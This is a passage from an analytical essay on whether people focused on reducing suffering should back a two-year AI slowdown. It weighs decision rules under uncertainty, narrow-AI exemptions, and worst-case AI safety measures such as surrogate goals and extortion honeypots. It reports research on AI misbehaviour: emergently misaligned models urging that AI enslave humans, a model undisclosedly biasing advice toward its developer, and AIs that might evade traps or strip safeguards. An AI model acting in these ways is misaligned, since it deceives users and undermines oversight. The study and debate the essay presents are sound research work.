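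A surgeon needs the patient's consent, so Bostrom's own analogy supports Häggström. For a suffering-focused person, though, consent is not enough. The most likely victims of astronomical suffering are animals and digital minds, who have no vote, and a majority of people could agree to a future that was pleasant for people but dreadful for animals and digital minds. People in agony might also object that the healthy majority was voting to make them wait. They are probably too few to win such a vote, but their suffering would still matter.

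### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Häggström also recalls an older disagreement with Bostrom about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that lowering this risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking this literally as a guide to policy.

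The break-even model can produce equally uncomfortable results. In the example based on Sotala and Gloor's discussion, 10^16 minds are in agony around a single star. Just one year of their suffering would be about 500 million times the serious health-related suffering that people now endure in a year. If only human illness were weighed against it, a two-year delay would be justified even if it cut the probability of this outcome by less than one in a billion. Supporters of almost any policy could claim a reduction that small, and all of those policies would take priority over providing morphine to patients who lack it.

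In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to torture an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply the number of victims by the tiny chance that he isn't, the expected harm seems large enough that you should hand over the wallet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with deciding this way.

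Someone worried about AI can reply that she is in a different position. She might put the risk of astronomical suffering at several per cent, and nobody would call a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war too small to consider. The change in risk may still be tiny, but small changes can add up. A thousand precautions that each lowered the risk by one in 100,000 would together lower it by one percentage point, yet a person who ignored every change of that size would reject all of them.

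Her influence over the decision may also be tiny, but this does not change the comparison, because it shrinks both sides of the inequality by the same factor. If her support has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about the slowdown, it has the same chance of prolonging the suffering that the slowdown would prolong.

She could also avoid the problem by holding that each additional victim's suffering matters less, so that *A* has an upper limit. But this would be an odd position for someone who prioritises suffering, because it implies that the last of 10^16 victims hardly matters, even though that victim's pain is as bad as the first one's.

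The objection that nobody has evidence about such small changes is harder to answer. No one can tell a policy that lowers the risk by one in 2.5 million from one that raises it by the same amount. A huge value of *A* doesn't solve this problem, because it magnifies the harm of a delay that raises the risk as much as the benefit of one that lowers it. The larger the supposed catastrophe, the more the verdict depends on whether a guess about the delay's effect falls just above or just below zero.

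She can limit the problem by starting with the smallest fall in risk that she could defend with reasons, such as a named safeguard that developers would have time to adopt, and then working out how large the catastrophe must be to justify the delay. If the two-year slowdown would cut the risk by one percentage point, it is worth supporting as long as the catastrophe is bigger than 40 years of present suffering. If it would cut the risk by a tenth of a point, the threshold is 400 years. Astronomical suffering would far exceed both thresholds, so she would not need to rely on a one-in-a-billion chance to justify the delay. If she can defend a reduction of only one in a billion, she is using the size of the catastrophe to make up for a lack of evidence.

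## Deciding when the long-term effect of delay is unknown

Suppose the suffering-focused person has considered all the arguments and still cannot tell whether the two-year slowdown would raise or lower the risk of astronomical suffering. Developers might use the time to protect digital minds, or a less careful rival might use it to catch up. She can roughly estimate how much present suffering the slowdown would prolong, which is 0.4 years' worth if the relievable share is 0.2. She must still support the slowdown, oppose it or stay out of the argument, and she could use any of several rules to decide.

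### Acting on the best guess

The simplest rule is to choose whichever option looks better, however slightly. Suppose she sees a 51 per cent chance that the slowdown lowers the risk by one percentage point and a 49 per cent chance that the slowdown raises it by one. Under the break-even model, she should support the slowdown if the catastrophe would equal more than 2,000 years of present suffering, as astronomical suffering easily would. If she swapped the two percentages, she should oppose it.

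A commenter on Barnett's 2025 post argued that even a small cut in the risk of catastrophe, including s-risks, is worth so much that a few years' delay hardly matters. Barnett replied that this makes delay the default without evidence. He argued that if we know almost nothing about what AI systems will value, their values might be better than ours, and a delay could do lasting harm by entrenching human values. The same logic would then favour acceleration. He also thinks a 51 to 49 judgement is too fragile to justify a pause, because someone who decided everything this way would keep changing strategy as new arguments came in.

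A defender of expected value can reply that someone who thinks a slowdown slightly better, but opposes it because her evidence is weak, is backing the option she thinks worse. Changing course has drawbacks, but she can include them in the calculation and require a larger expected advantage before she commits. If her judgement could easily change, she should find out more first, as long as the decision can wait.

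This answers the worry about constantly changing strategy, but not Barnett's more basic objection that the estimate is poorly supported. A casino knows from millions of spins that it wins 51 per cent of its bets, whereas her 51 per cent is a guess that might have been 45 after a different week's reading. Expected value theory treats both estimates of 51 per cent alike. It seems wrong to make sick people wait two more years for relief because of a number she could not defend against someone who said 49.

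Barnett prefers to judge by effects that we can analyse with some confidence, especially those on people alive now, and on that basis he favours acceleration. But the far future could outweigh everything he counts, so the difficulty of predicting it is not a sufficient reason to leave it out.

### Admitting cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no adequate grounds to judge whether an act's total effects are good or bad. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished a harmless form of it from a troubling one. Helping a stranger across the road might eventually lead to a war or prevent one, but we have no more reason to expect the first outcome than the second, so we can let the possibilities cancel out. We can't do this when we have specific reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them, as with delaying AI.

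Mogensen compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation provides bed nets that save children's lives, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets seem much better. But saving lives also affects population growth, and through it the economy, natural resources and politics. If those effects are far larger than the immediate ones and we can't tell whether they are good, we can't say that the nets are better overall.

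Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, assign invented numbers to this case. A saved child is worth 10, a granted wish is worth 1, and the future is worth −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. After a donation to Make-A-Wish, the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent, so the expected total is 6. After a donation for nets, the chance could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent, because the evidence does not favour any one figure. The expected total could be anything from 15 down to −60.

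They represent the donor's belief with the whole range of probabilities. One option is better overall only if it does at least as well at every probability in the range and better at one or more. The nets do better than the other charity at 30 per cent and worse at 80 per cent, so neither charity is better overall and the donor may choose either.

The slowdown can have the same structure. Suppose it might change the probability of catastrophe by anything from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.1, and the catastrophe would cause as much suffering as 10,000 years at the present rate. In the long term, the slowdown might then prevent or cause up to 10 years' worth of suffering. Once we include the 0.4 years' worth that it prolongs, the range runs from 9.6 years' worth prevented to 10.4 caused, so she may support or oppose it.

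This is different from an exact tie, where one extra headache would be enough to settle the choice. Here, nearly five months' worth of the world's present suffering doesn't change what she may do.

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, has reached a similar conclusion about AI. According to *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a forum essay written in response to him, he sees no justified reason to prefer either pausing AI or continuing, because neither is better in every possible future. The essay proposes comparing the worst case of each option instead, but concedes that this also produces a tie between pausing and continuing. The tie is unsurprising because a terrible lock-in could follow either choice.

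### Bracketing

Many people would still give to the malaria charity, because they know it helps the children who get the nets. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into a rule called *bracketing*, which means deciding by the effects that one is not clueless about. The simpler version, which they call "bottom-up", has four steps:

1. List everyone the choice could affect.
2. For each of them, compare the options on every probability in the range.
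3. Set aside anyone for whom the better option depends on which probability is right.
4. Add up the effects on everybody else and choose the option with the better total.

In the charity case, the donor sets aside future generations, and the nets come out ahead by 10 to 1. In the slowdown case, the suffering-focused person sets aside the possible victims of a future catastrophe. She should then oppose the slowdown because of the 0.4 years' worth of present suffering it would prolong, which made no difference before she set those victims aside.

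Bottom-up bracketing can go badly wrong, though, by favouring an option that is certain to prevent less suffering. Suppose a decision-maker knows that pressing ahead with AI would spare a patient 1 unit of pain. She also knows that a slowdown would spare one of two future beings 20 units, while pressing ahead would spare the other 10, but she has no idea which being is which. Because she can't tell which option is better for either being, she sets both aside and presses ahead for the patient's sake. This prevents 11 units of suffering in total, when the slowdown would have prevented 20.

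Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a "top-down" version. The decision-maker makes each group as large as she can without becoming clueless about the total effect on its members. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. In this example the patient and both future beings form a single group, so the slowdown ranks higher. The verdict doesn't change in the charity case, or for the original slowdown if she treats the future as one block.

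The pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) defends the simpler version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. On this view, moral reasons come from individuals, and only the patient has a definite reason to prefer one option to the other. This may appeal to someone who thinks of ethics as answering each person's complaint, but it should not appeal to someone who wants less suffering, because following it would mean knowingly choosing the option that leaves more.

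People who focus on the far future often respond to cluelessness by arguing that lock-in would make later events more predictable. Kollin and colleagues reply that we can know a lock-in would be terrible without knowing which of our actions make it less likely. They cite Simon Friederich's examples of precautions that might backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a biological weapon. A slowdown meant to improve the first dominant AI's values could similarly give the lead to a developer with worse values.

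Greaves and MacAskill are more confident. They doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities would include one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues think this underestimates our ignorance. A suffering-focused person could accept Greaves and MacAskill's claim and still not know whether such work reduces suffering, because the claim is about lives saved.

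### Where bracketing runs into trouble

Present patients may also have to be set aside, because the overall effect of delay on them may be unknown too. Suppose the slowdown would prolong a woman's pain by 0.4 years in expectation, but might also raise or lower her chance of living under a cruel AI-backed regime by up to half a percentage point. If the regime would mean 40 years of similar pain for her, that change in risk is equivalent to at most 0.2 years of pain, so the slowdown is still worse for her. If those years would be ten times as painful, the change is equivalent to up to two years, and nobody can say which option is better for her.

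Kollin and colleagues suggest that the units could be short periods of a life, or regions of space and time, instead of whole people. She could then count the woman's next few years and set aside her later ones. Using regions also avoids the problem that a delay would change who meets whom and therefore who is born. But a region of space has no moral importance of its own, so it is odd for a decision about suffering to depend on how we divide space.

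A suffering-focused person may also be clueless about how delay would affect farmed animals, since AI could either shrink or expand factory farming. If she sets them all aside, she decides on the basis of human patients alone and leaves out what may be most of the world's present suffering. If she is confident that AI would expand shrimp farming, she has a reason to support the slowdown for the sake of shrimp and a reason to oppose it for the sake of patients. If she also has no idea how much shrimp can suffer, she can't weigh the two groups against each other, and neither version of bracketing gives an answer.

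Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. The table uses numbers from Kollin and colleagues, relabelled to fit a choice about delay. Higher numbers are better, and the decision-maker has no idea which of the two futures will happen.

| Option | Patients | Future beings, if future A happens | Future beings, if future B happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Two years | 1 | 20 | 2 |
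| Ten years | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Not delaying beats a two-year delay, because the effect on future beings is unclear and patients do better with the shorter wait. A two-year delay beats a ten-year delay for the same reason. But a ten-year delay beats not delaying, because future beings gain at least 8 in either future and patients lose only 2. Someone who paid a little each time to trade her option for one that beats it could end up with the option she started with and less money.

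Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her compare whole plans. She first rules out any plan that would leave her with a needless loss, then applies bracketing to the rest. They admit that this may not be the best solution, particularly when she could gather information that would change what she is clueless about. This gap is serious for a decision about delay, since one of the main reasons to delay is to learn more.

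Even if bracketing works, it may give only a weak reason to act. Impartial Partially quotes DiGiovanni's own doubt that he still cares about the effects he has set aside. The reply is that we already accept something similar. Suppose that saving a life also has an equal chance of doing enormous good or enormous harm in the distant future. We would save the life, although the distant effects matter to us. But there we know that the distant effects cancel out in expectation, and a clueless person doesn't know this. Bracketing therefore gives her a weaker reason to oppose the slowdown than she would have if she knew that the slowdown left s-risk unchanged.

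### Keeping options open

Someone who does not know whether a delay is better might still choose it, because people can end a delay if they change their minds but cannot end a lock-in.

The value of this freedom depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose there is a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe from a hidden flaw in the values of the leading AI systems. Suppose also that two years of testing would have a one in ten chance of finding the flaw, and that developers would then fix it. The slowdown would cut the risk by half a percentage point, but only if someone ran the tests.

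Continuing for now also keeps open the option of pausing later. Some people prefer to wait because more capable systems could help with safety research and the public may not tolerate a second pause. But nobody knows when the last safe moment to pause will be, and missing it means losing the option for good. So the argument from reversibility favours stopping well before systems become dangerous, which may or may not mean now.

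Even if a government can lift a pause, it can't always undo the effects. If a reckless developer catches up during the two years, lifting the pause doesn't restore the careful developer's lead. So she can't tell from the pause's reversibility whether it makes a terrible lock-in more likely.

Some pauses are also hard to end. Bans on human cloning in many countries show no sign of ending, although scientists who halted certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 soon resumed them under new safety rules. As in the earlier example, even a 1 per cent chance that a pause becomes permanent could add more expected suffering than the planned two years. Unlike a lock-in, a permanent ban is something any later generation could lift, but that would not help the generations before it.

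Gloor criticises a similar argument about extinction, that we should make sure humanity survives so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. He points out that if wise and compassionate people are in charge by then, most of the danger has already passed. The worst futures are mostly ones in which such people never get to decide. Similarly, postponing a decision about AI is useful only if the people who make it later are likely to choose at least as well.

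A slowdown is reversible for the people who decide on it, but not for a man who spends it dying in pain, because ending it doesn't undo his suffering. Someone who adds up suffering can reply that his suffering is limited, while a lock-in could torment far more people for far longer. That is true, but her argument now depends on the size of the harm rather than on reversibility, so she again needs to know whether the slowdown makes such a lock-in more or less likely.

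### Allowing for other values

She may also doubt her own moral view. She could allow for this by weighting each view's estimate of the stakes by how plausible she finds that view. Suppose she gives 80 per cent to a view that puts present victims first and 20 per cent to strict negative utilitarianism. If the first implies that the slowdown does 0.4 years' worth of harm and the second that it prevents 1,000 years' worth, the weighted total favours the slowdown. Views with astronomical stakes nearly always determine the result of this method, however implausible she finds them.

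Gloor mentions an alternative, an imagined "moral parliament" in which each view has delegates in proportion to its plausibility. The delegates for present victims would hold 80 of 100 seats and could refuse to support the slowdown unless patients got something in return.

Neither method helps much if she is clueless under the moral view she finds most plausible. DiGiovanni's extension of bracketing to this problem would let her set aside moral views under which she can't compare the options. If strict negative utilitarianism leaves her clueless but a duty to today's victims counts against the slowdown, she should oppose it. The drawback is that her decision could rest on a view she finds fairly implausible, just because it is the only one under which she can compare the options.

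Gloor thinks that even people who are sure of their own values should give extra weight to policies that are good by other people's values and less to policies that are bad by them, especially if those values are widespread or potential allies hold them. Everyone can achieve more if people help each other when they give up little by doing so and avoid spoiling each other's plans. He adds that Kantian ethics, Derek Parfit's work and decision theory support similar conclusions. Vinding also favours cooperation, which people who prioritise suffering particularly need because they are a minority.

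On AI, Gloor lists buying "more time to think" as a rule of thumb that probably helps both people trying to prevent terrible futures and people hoping for wonderful ones. But he was discussing safety research, and a worldwide slowdown hurts some people whom a research project does not.

Cooperation matters most when she suspects that a slowdown would do slightly more harm than good, perhaps because she agrees with Stafforini that futures under human control would contain more suffering than uncontrolled ones. Other people want the slowdown because they think it could save their lives. If her estimate is barely better than a guess, she gives up little by not campaigning against them, and she could offer her support in return for rules that protect digital minds. She could also ask for a firm end date and for money to supply morphine to patients who now go without it. Both would make the slowdown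 easier to accept for people who put present victims first.

The obvious weakness of this approach is that animals and digital minds, who would have no vote on launching superintelligence, can't bargain either. A suffering-focused person would have to bargain on their behalf.

She could also decline to take a side. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* says only that pausing "raises difficult questions". It suggests that general work, such as building a field of suffering-focused AI governance, may be useful however AI develops.

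| Rule | Verdict on the two-year slowdown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | Support it at 51 to 49 if the catastrophe would be large enough, and oppose it at 49 to 51 | A slightly different guess reverses the verdict |
| Accept cluelessness | Either choice is permissible | Even a great deal of present suffering makes no difference |
| Compare worst cases | Tie | It ignores how likely the worst cases are |
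| Bracketing | Oppose it if AI would relieve present suffering | The verdict depends on how one divides up those affected, and there may be none once animals count |
| Keep options open | Support it if it has a credible end and people use the time to learn | Ending it may not undo its effects, and those who suffered meanwhile get nothing back |
| Allow for moral uncertainty and other people's values | Accept it if its terms also help those who must wait | Animals and digital minds cannot bargain |

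## Choices besides a general delay or a general speed-up

Vinding doubts that campaigning for a pause is among the best ways to reduce future suffering. He thinks people could probably achieve more with the same time by working to prevent the worst AI failures, or by persuading others to take s-risks seriously. Many suffering-focused writers similarly hold that how people build AI matters more than when they build it. Their proposals are useful to someone who cannot tell whether a slowdown would help, because several don't require a slowdown and others would make one less harmful.

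### Slowing general AI while narrow AI continues

A slowdown need not cover every kind of AI. Governments could restrict general systems that plan and act on their own, while developers kept working on narrow systems that do one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or finding molecules that might relieve pain. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this approach "differential intellectual progress" in 2012. They wanted progress that reduces risk to take priority over progress that increases it. Tomasik agrees, but would replace "risk" with "suffering".

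Exempting narrow AI would reduce the immediate harm of a delay, because patients would not have to wait for whatever narrow AI can provide. It should also add little risk, since a program that only designs nutrients for cultivated meat could not seize power.

But narrow AI may not provide much of the relief expected from AI. Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on AI scientists as able as the best human ones, and those would be general systems. If he is right, a delay would prolong a great deal of suffering, and exempting narrow AI would prevent only part of it.

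It is also hard to say which systems are narrow. A medical AI that reads the literature, plans experiments and orders supplies would be useful partly because it is general, but its developer would have an incentive to call it medical. Narrow systems can also cause harm. The methods that improve plant proteins could help breeders produce chickens that grow faster. If AI would otherwise expand factory farming, exempting all narrow systems would lose one of the benefits of delay. Exempting only named uses, such as painkillers and alternative proteins, would avoid this.

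### Slowing the intelligence explosion

Another possibility is to slow AI mainly when it starts to improve itself. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) discusses how to slow an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. Many important decisions could come at once during such a period, and slowing it would give people more time to make them.

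He sees two main obstacles. If the United States slowed down, China could speed up, and progress might be so fast that even a brief burst would put China ahead. It is also hard to write enforceable laws against better software, and better software alone might make AI far more capable. But he thinks the leaders of both countries would want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, because they could lose power. Each country would probably find out if the other broke an agreement, which makes cooperation easier.

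A country with a large lead could slow down without losing it. For example, it could choose not to pool its companies' computing power, since pooling would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. It could also require people to take part in decisions about AI research, which would limit the research to the pace at which people can work. Alternatively, several countries could build AI together, or agree to limit the number of chips and power stations they build each year.

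The danger for a suffering-focused person is that the leader could become a tyrant. MacAskill shares this worry and prefers plans that divide power among several companies or countries. His suggestion to give AI systems a right to good treatment, or to make developers pay them for their work, suits her better. It would make development more expensive and therefore slower, and would give digital minds some protection. He thinks this would need an international agreement, which would be very difficult to verify.

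MacAskill does not put suffering first. He estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things, so his *w* is between 0.1 and 0.25. He suspects that improving good futures is usually a higher priority than preventing s-risks, though he is far from certain. People with quite different values could therefore jointly support a slowdown at this stage.

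### Conditions for ending a delay

A delay with a fixed end date may end before anyone is ready, but a delay until AI is "safe" may never end. Governments could combine the two by agreeing to a two-year slowdown that lapses unless they vote to renew it, and by publishing in advance the conditions that would make renewal unnecessary.

Most people would want conditions on control, such as requiring that developers can reliably shut their systems down. A suffering-focused person would add conditions on values, such as requiring developers to publish them for outsiders to check. Developers might also have to agree on how rival systems should respond to threats.

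MacAskill favours expiry dates for major new laws and institutions, especially where nobody yet knows the right answer. He gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project. The drawback is that everyone may devote a lot of resources to gaining influence whenever renewal comes up.

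Conditions that are too demanding would turn a short delay into a long one. If governments renew a two-year slowdown with probability *p* each time, its expected length is 2/(1 − *p*) years. That is four years if *p* is 50 per cent and 20 years if it is 90 per cent. With a relievable share of 0.2, a 20-year delay would prolong four years' worth of present suffering, ten times as much as the planned two-year delay would.

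Conditions can also be too easy to meet, because developers can train a system to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Conditions on a system's values are especially vulnerable to this. They may also be the first to be dropped in negotiations, since governments that agree about shutting systems down may not agree about animal welfare.

### Making failures less terrible

Some safety researchers try to ensure that if an AI fails, it does not cause mass suffering. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) calls such precautions "fail-safe" measures. He points out that reaching utopia requires the right people to build the AI, choose good values, describe those values correctly and get them into the system. Avoiding the worst outcomes might be much easier, because it does not require all of these steps to succeed.

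One of his suggestions is to give an AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal to use if its main goal fails certain safety checks. Another is to use a "dummy goal" in experiments, which would be interesting enough to test a system's intelligence but fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly escaped and became very powerful.

Baumann uses the broader term "worst-case AI safety" for technical work that reduces s-risks, including s-risks from AI systems that work as intended. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* collects ideas of this kind. For instance, researchers could give an AI a tempting opportunity to gain power through extortion, and shut it down if it attempted the extortion. They could also train a separate system to argue that each plan the AI proposed would cause suffering on a vast scale.

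These ideas have serious weaknesses. A sufficiently intelligent AI might recognise the trap, and any AI has a reason to remove a safeguard that gets in the way of its goals. Detecting suffering is also difficult because nobody agrees on how to define it. In a comment on Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Gloor later called most of his 2016 ideas inapplicable and "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the best work on alignment. He preferred research on bargaining and threats.

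One product of that research is the *surrogate goal*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as equally bad. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Similarly, an AI that cared about suffering could treat some harmless event as being as bad as suffering. A rival would then have no need to threaten to torment anyone.

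Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this on language models in 101 scenarios. They wanted the models to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as to ordinary threats. Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than further training or a procedure with three steps:

1. The model checks whether the situation contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
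2. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one.
3. The model responds to the rewritten threat in a fresh conversation, with no sign that the original threat was harmless.

The last step matters because a model may be less likely to give in if it has information that nobody will get hurt. Further training and the three-step procedure were about equally accurate, but the procedure had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour.

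That is encouraging, but the models only had to choose between giving in and refusing, whereas powerful AI systems could negotiate in many other ways. The threatening party must also believe that the surrogate goal is real. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists further obstacles from its work in 2026. An AI might expect to do better by rejecting such an arrangement, for example because it wants to look aggressive or fears that its rival will demand more.

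Other researchers study how models become malicious. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, in some cases half the time. They claimed, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses on traits such as spite and sadism, on the view that an indifferent misaligned AI would be better than a cruel one.

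One remedy is to instruct a model to show a bad trait during training, then drop the instruction when people use the model. This makes the model less likely to show the trait in general, but researchers have found that prompts resembling the instruction can still bring it out.

Worst-case safety work eases the conflict over delay because it can lower the risk of astronomical suffering without making any patient wait longer for treatment. Since there is no delay to justify, it doesn't have to reduce risk by any minimum amount to break even, and even a small reduction is a gain if the money could not have done more good elsewhere. The sums are also modest. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to raise $400,000 for its 2026 budget, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

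The research could still do harm, and the Center is studying how its own proposals might backfire. For the research to help, developers also have to adopt the results. Baumann expects companies to pay for alignment, because customers want AI that does what they ask, but he sees no similar commercial reason to guard against s-risks. A slowdown would therefore help this work most if developers had to use the time to adopt safeguards against s-risks.

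### A moratorium on artificial sentience

In 2021, Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He feared an explosion of suffering, because people could make an enormous number of copies of a suffering machine before they understood what they had made.

The proposed ban on sentient AI is attractive to someone who prioritises suffering. If the machines that design drugs feel nothing, the ban would not delay them, so it would prolong little of today's suffering. She would also give up less than most people would, because she sees little loss if happy digital minds never exist.

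The ban's main weakness is that nobody knows which machines are conscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no current system was a strong candidate, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the theories' criteria. A developer could build such a system by accident, or could choose not to investigate the risk and so avoid taking it "knowingly". If consciousness turned out to come with general intelligence, the ban would become a general moratorium on advanced AI, which would prolong suffering. The ban also wouldn't stop an uncontrolled AI from creating conscious machines.

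No government appears to have adopted Metzinger's ban. Attention has instead turned to how to treat AI systems that might be sentient. MacAskill notes that Anthropic has hired staff to work on AI welfare and wants other companies to do the same. He says the discussion so far is mostly about which systems are conscious and about rights such as being turned off on request or not having to suffer. He wants people to discuss economic and political rights soon too, but warns that giving AI systems too many rights too early could make it easier for them to escape human control.

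Welfare rights are less ambitious than a ban, because they allow sentient machines to exist and then try to protect them. They also depend on somebody noticing when a machine suffers. MacAskill expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. If he is right, we could learn very little from a machine's silence about whether it was suffering.

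### Interim values for AI

People may not settle their moral disagreements before AI becomes powerful. Developers could still give AI systems provisional values that forbid causing extreme suffering and leave most other questions open. Nearly every moral view condemns torture, so these values should be easier to agree on than a complete theory of ethics.

It matters whether preventing suffering is a goal the AI pursues or a limit on what it may do. An AI whose only goal was to minimise suffering might decide to kill everyone, which is the world destruction objection applied to AI. A rule against causing suffering would not give the AI a reason to do that, but it would also give it no reason to help anyone already in pain.

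If an AI values each additional happy mind without limit, enough happy minds will outweigh any finite penalty for causing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks a rule of this kind is more promising for an AI whose other goals have an upper limit. It also mentions a moral parliament inside the AI, in which delegates who oppose suffering hold a large share of the votes, perhaps a majority.

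MacAskill would rather give AI a good way of thinking about ethics than a finished list of values. An AI that reasons fairly well about ethics may correct its own mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep those values. Good values could also limit the damage if people lost control of AI. An AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them in peace on Earth, and would be less likely to torture simulations of its enemies. But he doubts that companies will build AI that is uncertain about ethics, because they want predictable products that avoid controversy.

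An AI that acts on its own moral values may be harder to control. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained some models to be virtuous, others to be subordinate to human authorities, and others to be generally helpful and harmless. The subordinate models were less willing to do things that could threaten humanity if a very powerful AI did them, but users could more easily get them to do other harmful things. A suffering-focused person therefore has to weigh the danger of an AI that resists correction against that of an AI that obeys a cruel owner. The experiment does not show which would cause more suffering.

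Values can also distort an AI's advice without the user knowing. In a 2026 study that the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises, Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to pop when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, its developer, than in OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose this influence. A model whose values included chicken welfare might similarly bias its estimates of the future cost of cultivated meat. The bias might help some chickens at first, but people who discovered it would have good reason to stop trusting the model. Developers who adopt interim values should therefore publish them and make sure people can still change them.

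### Helping today's victims while waiting

People who support a delay can also pay to relieve some of the suffering it prolongs. They could start with morphine, an existing treatment. The Lancet Commission estimated that the opioids missing from palliative care would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices countries then paid. Training nurses and changing restrictive laws would add to this cost.

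Governments could pay or require farmers to raise slower-growing breeds of chicken. Neither measure depends on AI or makes a bad lock-in more likely, so someone who is clueless about the far future can support both.

However, these measures don't require a delay either. The morphine counts in a slowdown's favour only if the slowdown causes governments to buy it, for instance because the agreement includes the spending. Governments might also accept the delay and then fail to pay. Supporters could guard against this by asking for the money at the start.

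### Suffering-focused AI governance

The Center for Reducing Suffering gives reasons for and against concentrating on AI. People may have only a short time to prevent a bad lock-in. But AI might spread slowly through society, as electricity did, and a few altruists may have little influence over an industry under strong commercial pressure. Many other people already work on AI, so a few more may add little.

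It suggests taking AI seriously without neglecting everything else. It recommends building a field of suffering-focused AI governance and researching artificial suffering, cooperation between AI systems and worst-case safety. It also advises people to be ready to act more directly if necessary.

Supporters of suffering-focused AI governance want researchers to check whether policies proposed for security or economic reasons would also reduce suffering, and to work out how to improve those that wouldn't. A treaty limiting large training runs, for example, might not cover animals or digital minds. Researchers would look for the problems where AI could affect suffering most, where progress seems possible and where few people are working.

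This is a sensible way to use limited influence, because changing one clause in a treaty is easier than obtaining the treaty. But building a field takes years, and the important decisions may come before the field is established. The middle course also does not settle whether to support a particular slowdown, so someone who faces that choice still needs to estimate its effects.

### A worked example

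Suppose governments agree to a two-year slowdown of general AI, with published conditions for ending it. Narrow AI for medicine and alternative proteins can continue. The governments also agree to pay for morphine and better conditions on chicken farms. The starting figures for patients and chickens are the earlier estimates, but all the effects below are invented to show the method.

If the relievable share is 0.2 for both seriously ill people and broiler chickens, slowing all AI for two years would prolong 0.4 years' worth of each group's present suffering. If narrow AI still brought half of the relief on time, 0.2 years' worth would be prolonged instead.

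About 60 million people go without palliative care, and each suffers for roughly a hundred days a year. If the agreement reaches a tenth of them and removes half of those days, it prevents 600 million days of suffering over two years, or about 0.08 years' worth of the world's serious health-related suffering. The slower-growing breed and better standards reduce a broiler's disabling pain by about two thirds. If a twentieth of all broilers get them, the agreement prevents about 0.07 years' worth of broiler suffering over the same two years.

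| Years' worth of present suffering | Serious illness | Broilers |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged by slowing all AI for two years | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Relieved on time by narrow AI | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Relieved by spending under the agreement | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Still prolonged | 0.12 | 0.13 |

For a catastrophe equal to 100 years of present suffering, the slowdown now has to cut the risk by only 0.12 or 0.13 percentage points instead of 0.4. If governments would have paid for the morphine and the farm reforms anyway, the required cut is 0.2 points. If there is a one in four chance that developers fail to meet the conditions and the slowdown lasts another two years, its expected length is 2.5 years and the required cut for illness rises from 0.12 to about 0.15 points, provided that the spending continues.

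Farm reforms could do much more than this if they outlast the slowdown. Ten years of better conditions for a twentieth of broilers would prevent as much suffering as all broilers experience in 0.33 years, which is more than the slowdown would add. But reforms are often slow to begin, as the European Union's cage ban was, so a two-year agreement might end before many birds had benefited.

The exemption for narrow AI could also make the slowdown less effective, for instance if developers disguised general systems as medical ones. In this example, the exemption relieves 0.2 years' worth of suffering. If the catastrophe would equal 100 years of present suffering, the exemption is worth having if it weakens the slowdown's effect on the risk by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would equal a million years, the limit is 0.00002 percentage points, and almost any loophole would do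 more harm than good.

So a person who expects a vast catastrophe should be strict about exemptions and rely more on reforms to morphine access and farming, which don't give developers a loophole. She might still accept an exemption if governments would otherwise refuse to sign an agreement, since a slightly weaker slowdown could reduce the risk more than no slowdown.
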